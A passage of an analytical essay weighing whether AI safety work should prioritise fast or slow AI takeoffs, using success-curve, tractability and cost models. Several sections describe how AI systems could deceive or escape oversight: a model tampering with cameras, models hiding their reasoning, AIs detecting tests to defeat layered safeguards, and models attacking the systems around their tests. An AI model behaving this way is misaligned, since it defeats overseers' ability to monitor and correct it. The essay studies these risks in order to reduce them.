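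So the multiplicative view seems closer to the truth for the problems that matter most, and it changes which early work is worth doing. Studying a well-measured fault by hand may save the AIs an afternoon's work, while better ways to check AI research would improve everything the AIs did afterwards. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's essay argued for working on oversight instead of one's favourite alignment problem, because the gains would help with everyone else's problems too. Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that, without first making progress on the underlying science, anyone could tell whether such oversight had made the AIs safe enough to use.

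## Is it worth working on the cases where success is least likely?

The case for early work on fast takeoffs has so far rested mostly on the assumption that the risk is equally tractable at either speed. But the features that make a fast takeoff dangerous, such as too little time to find and fix faults, also make the danger hard to reduce. If a takeoff would almost certainly end in catastrophe whatever people did beforehand, it would add a lot to the total risk, but researchers could remove very little of that added risk.

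### The success curve

People often describe this problem with a logistic curve, an S-shaped graph that shows how the chance of getting through the takeoff without a catastrophe rises with effort. At the bottom of the curve, so much else would have to go right that one more improvement hardly matters. Extra effort helps most in the middle, where the curve is steepest and the outcome could go either way. The curve flattens again at the top, where people would probably succeed anyway.

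If the chance of success is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On a logistic curve, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds. A small increase in the log-odds raises *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1.

| Chance of success before the push | Gain in percentage points | How many times as likely a case must be to match one at 50% |
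|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 250 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 13 |

Suppose the chance of success is 2% in a fast takeoff and 50% in a slow one, and a year's work raises the log-odds of success by the same small amount in both. The fast takeoff would have to be about 13 times as likely as the slow one for the work to be equally valuable there.

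This fits the earlier comparison, which multiplied each risk by the fraction of it that a unit of work would remove. On a logistic curve, that fraction is the probability of success, *p*, times the push. A push of 0.1 removes only about 0.2% of a very large risk when *p* is 2%, but about 5% of a smaller risk when *p* is 50%.

The curve also suggests that optimists and pessimists should work on different cases. If success is likely at any speed, the gain from a push is nearly proportional to the chance of failure, so an optimist should work on the cases that carry the most risk. If success is very unlikely at any speed, the gain is nearly proportional to *p*, so a pessimist should work on the cases where survival is most likely. Premise 3, that most of the risk lies in fast takeoffs, is a much better guide for optimists than for pessimists.

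Yudkowsky used the curve in a 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, to argue for giving up on some projects. In it, an investor asks a security expert to help a company whose trading drones have almost no protection against fraud. The investor thinks that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that tactful advice might multiply the odds by five, but if they start at a million to one against, they will still be 200,000 to one. She would rather help a project with a 15% chance, where it makes sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

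Few forecasters think a fast takeoff is as hopeless as that company. The AI Futures Project gives people a 25% chance of getting through an 18-month takeoff and about a 60% chance if regulation slows it by a year. The same push is about four fifths as valuable when the chance is 25% as when it is 60%. For someone who accepts these figures, the shape of the curve is only a minor objection to working on the faster case.

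### Hard problems and neglected ones

The reader who asked Cotton-Barratt and Ord whether their advice depended on the difficulty of alignment had an S-shaped curve in mind. Cotton-Barratt thought such a curve was plausible if the horizontal axis showed effort on a logarithmic scale. In that case, he said, an extra unit of work probably does more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle. People would need to understand the problem very well, and have good reason to trust their understanding, to draw a steep curve on an ordinary scale.

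His reasoning comes from a model he published in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. If people knew exactly how much work a problem needs, the chance of success would jump from 0% to 100% once that much work was done. If they can't guess the amount even to within a factor of ten, the chance rises gradually over a wide range of effort, which is why the earlier formula assumed logarithmic returns.

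The logarithmic scale distinguishes a hard problem from a neglected one. Suppose the odds of success are proportional to the total work, and people do ten times as much work in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. If the odds are even in the slow takeoff, they are one to ten in the fast one, which is a 9% chance of success. A push of a given size on the logarithmic scale adds only a third as much to the chance of success at 9% as at 50%. But an extra year of work gives ten times the push in the fast takeoff, because it adds ten times as large a share to the total. The extra year is therefore worth about 3.3 times as much in the fast takeoff.

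If the chance of success in the fast takeoff is 2%, the smaller amount of work explains only part of the difference from the slow takeoff. The problem must also be about five times as hard, perhaps because the AIs change so much between generations. An extra year of work is then worth only about 80% as much in the fast takeoff as in the slow one. So a low chance of success can be compatible with prioritising fast takeoffs if it results from neglect, but it is a reason against prioritising them if the problem is harder.

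Neglect stops being an advantage if the odds of success rise steeply enough with the amount of work done. If doubling the work quadruples the odds, a tenfold shortage of work cuts them a hundredfold, lowering the chance of success from 50% to about 1%. An extra year of work is then worth only 0.4 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. The odds could rise this steeply if safety depends on many measures working together, so that half of the measures provide much less than half of the benefit.

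Uncertainty can also make apparently hopeless work worthwhile. Suppose a researcher's best guess is that people have a 0.1% chance of getting through a fast takeoff, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 50%. Work that raises the log-odds of success by 0.1 then adds about 0.26 percentage points on average, roughly 25 times as much as her best guess alone implies. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 10% chance that the true figure is 50%.

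But finm (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that uncertainty reduces the value of work in the middle of the curve. The less anyone knows about how much effort a problem needs, the less likely one person's effort is to make the difference. Suppose someone puts the chance of getting through a slow takeoff at 50%, but only because they can't decide between Yudkowsky's view and an optimist's. If the true figure is either 2% or 98%, a push adds only 0.2 percentage points either way, the same as in a fast takeoff with a 2% chance of success.

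Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the same model to compare work on AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him rough estimates. Their median estimates were that early AI was about a fifth as likely as late AI, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work. They also thought present work would be somewhat more relevant to the early case. When the medians are multiplied, direct work on early AI comes out about three times as valuable as direct work on late AI. In a second model, where present work mainly attracts more work later, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case.

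These figures concern when AI arrives, so they can't be used for takeoff speed. Such results are also fragile. Cotton-Barratt found that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the recommendation. He also wrote that people with a better idea of how difficult a problem is should model that directly. That advice matters more now, because researchers can test their methods on far more capable AIs than they could in 2015.

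### Where the two takeoffs fall on the curve

The curve may not be a reason to prioritise slow takeoffs if they are already fairly safe. In 2019, the safety researcher Rohin Shah made a very rough guess that there was a 90% chance AI would not cause extinction by acting against humanity, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). His main reason was that gradual progress would let developers fix faults as they appeared.

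The same push toward a good outcome is worth more when the chance of success is closer to 50%, and it is worth no more at 90% than at 10%. If a slow takeoff has a 98% chance of going well and a fast one has a 10% chance, the push is about 4.6 times as valuable in the fast one. People who think speed makes a very large difference may put the fast takeoff closer to 50% than the slow one.

Fast takeoffs may also be less hopeless than they sound. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, argued that people could avoid an AI takeover with moderate effort and luck. He put the chance of this above 10% even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He expected progress to be explosive by historical standards, with perhaps only months between roughly human-level AI and something far more capable, but he thought roughly human-level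 AIs could do a lot of work in those months.

Karnofsky thought it might be cheap and easy to make such AIs follow their developers' intentions. For example, developers could train some of them to look for signs of danger in others. If trustworthy AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, they could help improve security, persuade governments to set safety standards and do alignment research. He admitted that his account was vague and that every step could fail, but compared it to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

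The difficulty of managing a fast takeoff may also depend on whether it increases the number of AIs or the ability of each one. Karnofsky thought an explosion in the number of human-level AIs would be easier to manage. A million copies of an already tested system could still cause trouble, but testers would not have to understand a new kind of mind every week.

One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened since 2023. The most capable models at the time learned mostly by predicting human text, with very little reinforcement learning, and he thought this made them more likely to have humanlike concepts and less likely to learn to deceive their trainers. He expected this to change for the worse, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning. Even so, his essay is a good reason not to assume that the chance of success is near zero if a takeoff lasts only a few months.

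### Death with dignity

In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival was no longer a realistic goal. He suggested that people instead try to help humanity "die with dignity", which he defined in terms of the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance of survival rounds to 0% before and after. Yudkowsky published this on April Fools' Day, but Ladish (2022) noted in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that Yudkowsky said much the same on other days.

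Yudkowsky meant the new goal to keep people motivated. Someone who looks only at the chance of survival might see no point in a project that leaves it near zero, but people can still compare such projects by how much they raise the log-odds. Small contributions can also build on one another. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, ten projects that each double the odds would raise it to about 51%, with the first adding 0.1 percentage points and the last about 17.

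The last project deserves no more credit for that gain than any of the others. Removing any one of the ten would have lowered the final chance from 51% to 34%, so each is worth 17 points given the other nine. For the same reason, *p* in the formula should be the chance of success after everything other people will do, rather than the chance today. A field that looks hopeless may still be worth joining if many others will join it and succeed, but if nobody else will, the same contribution is worth only 0.1 points.

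Log-odds are a poor measure for choosing between fast and slow takeoffs, though. Doubling the odds counts as one bit whether the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 33% to 50%, but the second change prevents a catastrophe about 170 times as often. Comparing takeoffs by bits gained would therefore ignore the penalty that the success curve is meant to capture.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed that maximising average log-odds can also lead to worse choices. Suppose one plan gives people a 0.5% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to give them a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds are lower, so someone trying to maximise dignity would choose the first.

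Someone replied that log-odds are a useful short-term guide, for the same reason that a gambler who expects to make many more bets should stake only part of their money on each. The long-run aim is still to maximise the chance of survival. Used this way, dignity can help a person compare projects within one kind of takeoff, but it gives no reason to prefer the kind in which survival is least likely.

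### Planning for the more hopeful case

In another forum discussion, someone complained that people assume a slow takeoff because a fast one seems hopeless, and argued that if survival is hard in the world we live in, we should face that rather than "flinch away". Another person replied that nobody knows which world we live in. They gave a slow takeoff an 80% chance and a fast one 20%, and imagined two plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of working in a slow takeoff and no chance in a fast one, while plan B has a 5% chance in either. Overall, plan A has a 40% chance of working and plan B only 5%.

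With these numbers, plan B is better only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 90%. That comparison is fair if humanity has to choose a single plan, but an individual should compare what each plan adds. If a slow takeoff would go well 48% of the time without plan A and 50% of the time with it, plan A adds only 1.6 percentage points overall. If nobody would survive a fast takeoff without plan B, plan B adds one percentage point through fast takeoffs alone, and it may help in slow ones too.

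Choosing the more hopeful case becomes dangerous when people forget that they have chosen it. Yudkowsky warned about this in his 2022 post, where he imagined someone who decides to act as though a clever plan will work because everyone will die if it doesn't. In his view, such people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away each new obstacle for the same reason, and soon they are planning for a world that is almost certainly not the real one.

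Work on fast takeoffs could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance and decides to prepare for it. Her plan also requires companies to pause at the right moment, her method to work on much stronger AIs, and governments to adopt the method in time. If each has a 20% chance, her plan applies in only 0.08% of cases. She can still include such cases in her calculations if she remembers how unlikely they are.

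Yudkowsky also thought that desperate plans are usually less likely to work than they seem, and that many do harm. They also take people away from more realistic work that might leave humanity better placed to benefit from unexpected good news. He thought that if humanity survived, it would probably be because people had stayed realistic and were ready for a surprise that made the problem easier.

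Ladish accepted most of this advice but disliked talking about death. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player "plays to their outs" by preparing for the few cards that could still win the game. For a pessimist, a slow takeoff might be such an out. But one of Ladish's readers pointed out that, unlike a card player who knows what is in the deck, nobody knows every way humanity might survive. Someone who bets everything on one way might ruin others they haven't noticed. Ladish agreed that people have to find a realistic way to win before they play for it.

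### What survival would be worth

The calculations so far have treated every future without a catastrophe as equally good. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover should be multiplied by the expected value of the future if there is no takeover. Lowering the risk by one percentage point therefore does more good if the survivors are likely to build a good world.

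Taylor and MacAskill compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They approximate the value of each future by the chance that it turns out nearly as well as possible if AIs don't take over. They estimate that chance by multiplying the chances of avoiding several failures, each assuming that people have avoided the earlier ones.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
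|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| No major failure to reflect on values or bargain over them | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

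The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. To be as valuable as work that reduces takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, similar work in the 2027 scenario would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Both also rate 2035 above 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by 2045.

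Takeoff speed is only one of the differences between these scenarios. Taylor and MacAskill expect later takeoffs to be slower, partly because companies will probably automate software research before the slower work of designing and making chips. If each improvement in AI is harder to achieve, takeoff would also be both later and slower. But a later takeoff would also come after more years of scientific progress, with AI more widely used and China more influential, and these differences would result from the date rather than the speed.

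Taylor's figures give a rough idea of how much speed alone might matter. She estimates that if the United States gains a decisive lead, the chance that a small group seizes power there is 22% in the 2027 scenario and 10% in the 2035 one. If the slower takeoff accounted for the whole difference and nothing else changed, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise from 76% to about 86%, making the future about 13% more valuable. A slower takeoff might also help people choose better values, so the full effect could be larger.

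Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in their numbers. They write that on another day they could easily have rated the 2027 scenario highest. The extra factor in the calculation still applies. It probably favours slow takeoffs somewhat, but on these figures its effect is far smaller than the thirteenfold difference between a 2% and a 50% chance of success.

They also think the best use of resources depends on who has them. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start right away may do more to reduce takeover risk in the 2027 scenario, where skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders may do more in the 2035 scenario, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

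The comparison changes for work, such as protecting democracy, that aims to improve the future rather than prevent an AI takeover. This work matters only if people avoid a takeover, so its value is proportional to *p*, the chance that they do, with no factor of 1 − *p*. If *p* is 25% in a fast takeoff and 60% in a slow one, the same improvement is worth 2.4 times as much in the slow one.

### When low odds defeat the argument

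With *f* still the chance of a fast takeoff, write *s* for how far a unit of work pushes the log-odds and *v* for the value of the future if people succeed. Work on fast takeoffs then deserves priority when

*f* × *p*<sub>F</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>F</sub>) × *s*<sub>F</sub> × *v*<sub>F</sub> > (1 − *f*) × *p*<sub>S</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>S</sub>) × *s*<sub>S</sub> × *v*<sub>S</sub>.

The table shows how likely success in a fast takeoff must be for this to hold, assuming both futures are equally valuable. In the first two columns of results, a unit of work shifts the log-odds of success ten times as far in a fast takeoff, in line with the earlier estimate of the gap in human work. In the last two, it shifts them three times as far.

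| Chance of a fast takeoff | Tenfold push, 50% success in slow takeoffs | Tenfold push, 90% success in slow takeoffs | Threefold push, 50% success in slow takeoffs | Threefold push, 90% success in slow takeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 9% | 3% |
| 25% | 8% | 3% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% | 9% | Never | Never |

If fast and slow takeoffs are about equally likely, low tractability defeats the argument only when success in a fast takeoff is very unlikely, or when its neglectedness gives extra work little advantage. If that advantage is tenfold, even a 5% chance of success would be enough to justify priority. If the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10%, the argument holds only if fast takeoffs are much more neglected than slow ones and, unless slow takeoffs are already quite safe, there is also a good chance of success in fast ones.

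The table also assumes that more work helps at all. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack those problems. The neglect of those problems was not a reason to work on them. If making a three-month takeoff safe requires two years of consecutive experiments that people can't finish beforehand, *s*<sub>F</sub> is zero, and no amount of risk or neglect makes the work worthwhile.

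If people don't know whether a solution is possible in time, they can multiply the value of the work by the chance that it is. A one-in-five chance reduces a tenfold advantage from neglectedness to a twofold one. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely and the chance of success in a slow one is 50%, putting fast takeoffs first would then require about a 15% chance of success in a fast takeoff where a solution is possible, compared with 2.6% under the tenfold advantage.

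## Would safety methods built for a fast takeoff also work in a slow one?

A method that makes an AI safe on the first attempt, when nobody can repair it afterwards, should also make it safe when repair is possible. Safety work done for a fast takeoff would therefore probably still be useful in a slow one, which makes being wrong about the speed less harmful.

The earlier comparison of risk times tractability left this out. Suppose a unit of work removes a fraction *t*<sub>F</sub> of the risk in fast takeoffs and τ × *t*<sub>F</sub> of the risk in slow ones, so that τ (tau) is 0 if nothing carries over and 1 if everything does. This work beats work that helps only in slow takeoffs when

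*t*<sub>S</sub> / *t*<sub>F</sub> < *R*<sub>F</sub> / *R*<sub>S</sub> + τ.

Full transfer therefore adds 1 to the right-hand side. If fast takeoffs carry twice as much risk as slow ones, work on slow takeoffs has to be more than three times as effective as work on fast takeoffs to be the better choice, instead of more than twice. If fast takeoffs carry only a fifth as much risk, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1.2. So transfer matters most to people who think most of the risk lies in slow takeoffs.

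### A bridge built for tanks

Yudkowsky made this argument early, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He noted that a conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a conservative engineering plan assumes ten times as many, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted AI researchers to think like the engineer and assume that takeoff will last weeks or hours and that the first version must not contain a single irrecoverable error. Just as a bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan, an AI that stays friendly under those conditions would probably also be safe running a city's traffic lights.

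He considered a very rapid takeoff the most likely outcome anyway, so he didn't need robustness to justify his choice. Yudkowsky (2008) relied on robustness more directly in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wanted to ensure that the first powerful AI was friendly. He thought that if intelligence didn't jump sharply, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, and the earlier technical work would still leave them better off. He worried more about wrongly planning for slow-growing AIs, because those plans could fail catastrophically if one AI suddenly pulled ahead.

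Yudkowsky also acknowledged in the 2001 text that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve. He most favored overdesign where it took very little effort, and he advised people not to give up on it too soon, because it might take less effort than they expected. He didn't estimate how much effort it would take.

### Research on the worst case

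Preparing for a fast takeoff is one example of a wider approach, which is to look for methods that would work even if the facts turn out badly. Christiano described his version in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants a training method that never produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, whatever neural networks turn out to learn.

Christiano searches for a training method by alternating between proposing one and inventing a plausible story in which it fails. For example, people might train an AI by rating videos of the futures it predicts its plans would cause. The AI could then choose a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that people see a wonderful future that isn't real. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but the story is plausible enough for him to reject the method and look for another.

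The stories have to be possible. In one, an AI predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, but Christiano realised that the AI couldn't simulate a world in such detail if that world contained the computer it was running on. He then found a less extreme version that still worked.

By his standard, a method succeeds if nobody can find a plausible story in which it fails and it can compete with unsafe alternatives. He thought he had a 25% to 50% chance of finding such a method, and he would also count a clear explanation of why none exists as a success. A successful method would still need far more applied work than theoretical work. But it should work at any takeoff speed, because he would have designed it without assuming how quickly AI will advance.

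John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses the worst case to choose which problems to study. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that people will probably survive if engineers' usual cycle of finding and fixing faults works for AI, so research should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. He judges a method by whether it improves the chance of survival in those cases. Good test results aren't enough, and a method that gets them by hiding faults makes things worse. He compares training on human approval to a software executive paying developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently.

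Wentworth gives fast takeoff as only one reason trial and error can fail, and he doesn't consider it an especially robust one. Damage can also appear too slowly for a test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a test would have had to run for decades at a large scale to reveal the harm. So some worst-case research is also useful in a slow takeoff, which has its own faults that people can't find by testing.

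In the earlier example of repair cycles, half of the 60% risk comes from hidden faults and half from visible ones. A method that removes a tenth of the hidden risk lowers the total by 3 percentage points in both a three-month takeoff and a five-year one. A method that removes a tenth of the visible risk also lowers it by 3 points in the fast takeoff, but by only 0.003 points in the slow one, because ten repair cycles would already have removed nearly all of that risk. Both methods work at either speed, but only the one for hidden faults lowers the total risk much in a slow takeoff.

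### The cost to competing developers

Christiano rejects any method that would make an AI uncompetitive, however safe it is. For example, an AI might learn to predict things people can't observe, such as what code a computer is running. The predictions are valuable, but nobody can check them. A cautious developer who refused to use them would lose business to one who used them. A theorist might also prove that a safe method needs only a limited amount more resources than an unsafe one, but Christiano notes that it matters greatly whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much.

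A company might be able to use a safety method without falling behind its rivals in a fast takeoff but not in a slow one. Suppose a company is three months ahead and uses a method that makes every step take 50% longer. A six-month takeoff would then take it nine months, which would use up its lead exactly. A five-year takeoff would take it seven and a half years, and its rivals would finish more than two years earlier. Over five years, it could accept a slowdown of only 5% without falling behind.

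In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said they would accept a pause that applied to everyone, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and infer that each company would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did too.

Companies will pay for some safety. OpenAI accepted a computing overhead of about 20% for monitoring, though only after the Hugging Face break-in. In one debate, Christiano predicted that developers would spend 5% to 50% of their total investment on alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked, while his opponent expected 1% to 5%. A slow takeoff also gives researchers time to make a method cheaper and governments time to require it of everyone. So an expensive method could still be useful, but companies may not adopt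 it voluntarily.

### Harm from many systems or from people

A slow takeoff with many projects can be harder in at least one way than a fast takeoff by a single project. Yudkowsky himself, in his 2001 list of conservative assumptions, treated a world with many different AIs as harder than a world with one, because one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. A method that makes one AI safe does nothing about developers who don't use it. If a thousand groups can build a dangerous AI and 99% of them use the method, ten still don't. Yudkowsky's 2008 fallback of making most AIs friendly therefore works only if the friendly majority can contain the rest.

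Some safety features could become weaknesses. Researchers have proposed AIs that defer to their users, so that people can always correct them. This might have little downside if there were only one powerful AI. But as one forum commenter pointed out, a deferential AI would also go along with its user's mistakes, and in a world with many AIs, misaligned ones could exploit those mistakes.

An AI can also cause a disaster by doing what someone asked. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. It works, and he shares the plans online. He never thought to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb, so the model had no reason to mention it, and soon anyone can make a thermonuclear weapon at home. Training the model to follow instructions more faithfully wouldn't have prevented this. It also wouldn't prevent gradual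 disempowerment, in which people lose their influence even though each AI does what its owner wants.

### An AI that nobody builds

MIRI's early work on self-modification assumed an AI that approves a successor only after proving it is safe. Companies built large neural networks, which have no explicit axioms and don't prove that an action is safe before taking it. Even a complete solution to the logical problem MIRI studied would be hard to apply to these networks.

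Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, warned of this danger in a comment on one of Yudkowsky's early posts. He thought anyone who tried to make an AI friendly without a concrete design for the system would probably miss important things. He also expected that building the first AGI would take less time than solving friendliness.

A safety method designed for the wrong kind of AI is useless at any takeoff speed, but this mismatch is more likely in a slow takeoff because developers have more time to change their designs. A method that fits the networks of 2026 might work well in a takeoff that ends in 2027 but be obsolete in one that ends in 2035.

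Worst-case research partly aims to avoid this problem by assuming as little as possible. Some people object that the networks in Christiano's failure stories are unrealistically simple. He replies that a method is unlikely to succeed on complicated kinds of thinking if it fails on simple ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now has a plan for trained networks like the ones companies use. Researchers would detect structure in a network as it forms during training, use this to estimate the chance that the network will fail catastrophically, and then train the network to lower that estimate. They could do this without waiting for a single example of catastrophic behaviour, so the method would be useful for hidden faults and in fast takeoffs. So far, though, this is only a hope for what the research might achieve.

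### Work that trial and error would have done more cheaply

OpenAI's repair after the Hugging Face break-in shows that trial and error can fix a safety problem quickly. If a theorist had spent three years working out how to stop models from attacking the systems around their tests, that work would now be much less useful.

Wentworth would worry that OpenAI had only taught the model to hide the problem. But one of his readers objected that trial and error works better in some fields than others, depending on how quickly and clearly people learn from their mistakes. The reader added that researchers can sometimes restate a hard problem so that they can test ideas on small examples, and expected research without trial and error to be less productive, since most technical progress comes from it.

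Suppose researchers who can test their ideas remove four times as large a fraction of the risk per year as those who can't. Even if everything learned from work on fast takeoffs also applied to slow ones, that work would reduce total risk more only if fast takeoffs carried more than three times as much risk as slow ones. Christiano gave about even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He recommended doing theoretical and applied work in parallel.

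### MIRI's later record

In 2017, MIRI began a new research programme alongside its older theoretical work. Soares, then its executive director, was most excited about finding new foundations for an AI that people could align. These wouldn't depend on gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) includes Soares's view that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The work was also going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

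The argument from robustness didn't apply here, because MIRI had no finished method to carry over to a slow takeoff. MIRI also kept most of the research private by default, so other researchers couldn't build on it and outsiders can't judge whether parts of it would have been useful.

MIRI continued its older theoretical work after 2020, but that work also lost priority when MIRI changed its strategy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

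According to *MIRI updates*, the team working on the theory of agents was to leave MIRI at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to support others who warn the public about superintelligence and to work out in detail how to halt its development. By October, MIRI had started a channel for AI news and updated a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance.

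This history is evidence against the idea that preparing for the hardest case takes few resources. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020 alone, though not all of it on the failed programme, and after more than three years it had to look for a new plan. But the history doesn't show whether a finished method would have worked in a slow takeoff, since there wasn't one to try, or that trial and error would have done better. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, and they changed course because they thought time was short, not because they had come to expect a slow takeoff.

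Some of MIRI's knowledge may still have carried over. Its staff now explain to policymakers the dangers they spent years studying. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities in 2023 and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research, arguing that MIRI's theoretical experience could help regulators develop safety standards. Sharing expertise in this way would be less than Yudkowsky hoped for in 2008, but it doesn't depend on having solved alignment.

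### Would today's methods survive a takeoff of months?

Methods built for a slow takeoff can also work in a fast one. Most current safety research consists of testing methods on present models, which suits a slow takeoff. If some of its effect carries over to fast takeoffs, the case for working specifically on fast ones is weaker. Suppose fast takeoffs carry twice as much risk as slow ones, and work on them transfers fully to slow ones. Work on slow takeoffs then has to be three times as effective against its target risk to reduce total risk by the same amount if none of it transfers, but only one and a half times as effective if half of its effect does. If everything transfers in both directions, takeoff speed no longer affects which work to prioritize.

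The condition for this, as Harms wrote in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, is that the work people do to align AIs on Monday must still be relevant on Tuesday. In a slow takeoff, Tuesday's model is much like Monday's, but in a takeoff of months it might be a different kind of system.

Monitoring probably has the best chance of keeping up, because computers do most of it and developers can apply it to a new model on the first day. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dealing with serious alerts would be quick enough even in a three-month takeoff. Reading a model's written reasoning may fail early, since the most advanced internal models reportedly already hide or distort theirs. Recording what an agent does, such as which computers it contacts, would last longer because it depends less on how the agent thinks. Even that would fail against an AI that could tamper with the records or do harm in ways its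 monitors didn't recognise.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could in principle reveal a dangerous aim before the AI acts on it. That would be especially valuable in a fast takeoff, when people may not see any failures beforehand. One technique, representation engineering, looks for patterns inside a network that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then adjusts them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that the technique might fail if the behaviours that matter for safety don't correspond to stable patterns. If a new generation of AI arrived every week, researchers would also have to find the patterns again each time. AIs could do the searching, but someone would still have to verify that they had found the right patterns.

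Developers could also repeat honesty training on every new model, however fast the takeoff. It would be much harder to tell whether the training had worked, because people who rate the answers may reward lies they fail to notice. In a slow takeoff, later events would expose some of those lies in time for developers to change the training, but in a three-month takeoff many would be discovered too late.

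Developers plan to use several safeguards at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose there are three, and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time. But suppose that in 5% of cases the AI can tell when people are testing it, and this defeats all three. If each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, and the failures are independent in the other 95% of cases, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5.4%, nearly seven times as high.

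*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examined how far the main alignment techniques share the same weaknesses. It tentatively concluded that they share many, though they also differ considerably, and recommended giving special importance to techniques that fail under different conditions. A fast takeoff could cause every safeguard to fail at once if developers had tuned them all on weaker models and had no time to adjust any of them.

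Current safety methods could also improve during the takeoff if AIs did the research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. AIs could do a huge amount of this work, and he hopes the results would help people safely automate the rest of alignment research. On this view, it makes sense to start turning vague safety questions into ones with checkable answers now.

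A reader of Carlsmith's essay suspected that AI capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by their revenue or by how many chips the world produces, and they can try again after a failed experiment. Alignment ultimately depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and some failures are permanent. If the reader is right, AIs would improve detectors for known kinds of misbehaviour much faster than they improved people's ability to tell whether a superintelligence was honest, and a takeoff of months would leave little time to close that gap.

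## Is it better to prevent a fast takeoff or to prepare for one?

A technical researcher can reasonably assume that takeoff will be fast, because her results will hardly affect its speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that governments, large funders and others choosing a broader strategy should not assume this, because their decisions can change how likely a fast takeoff is. They also suspected that the AI safety community had given too little weight to this reason for pushing towards a slow takeoff.

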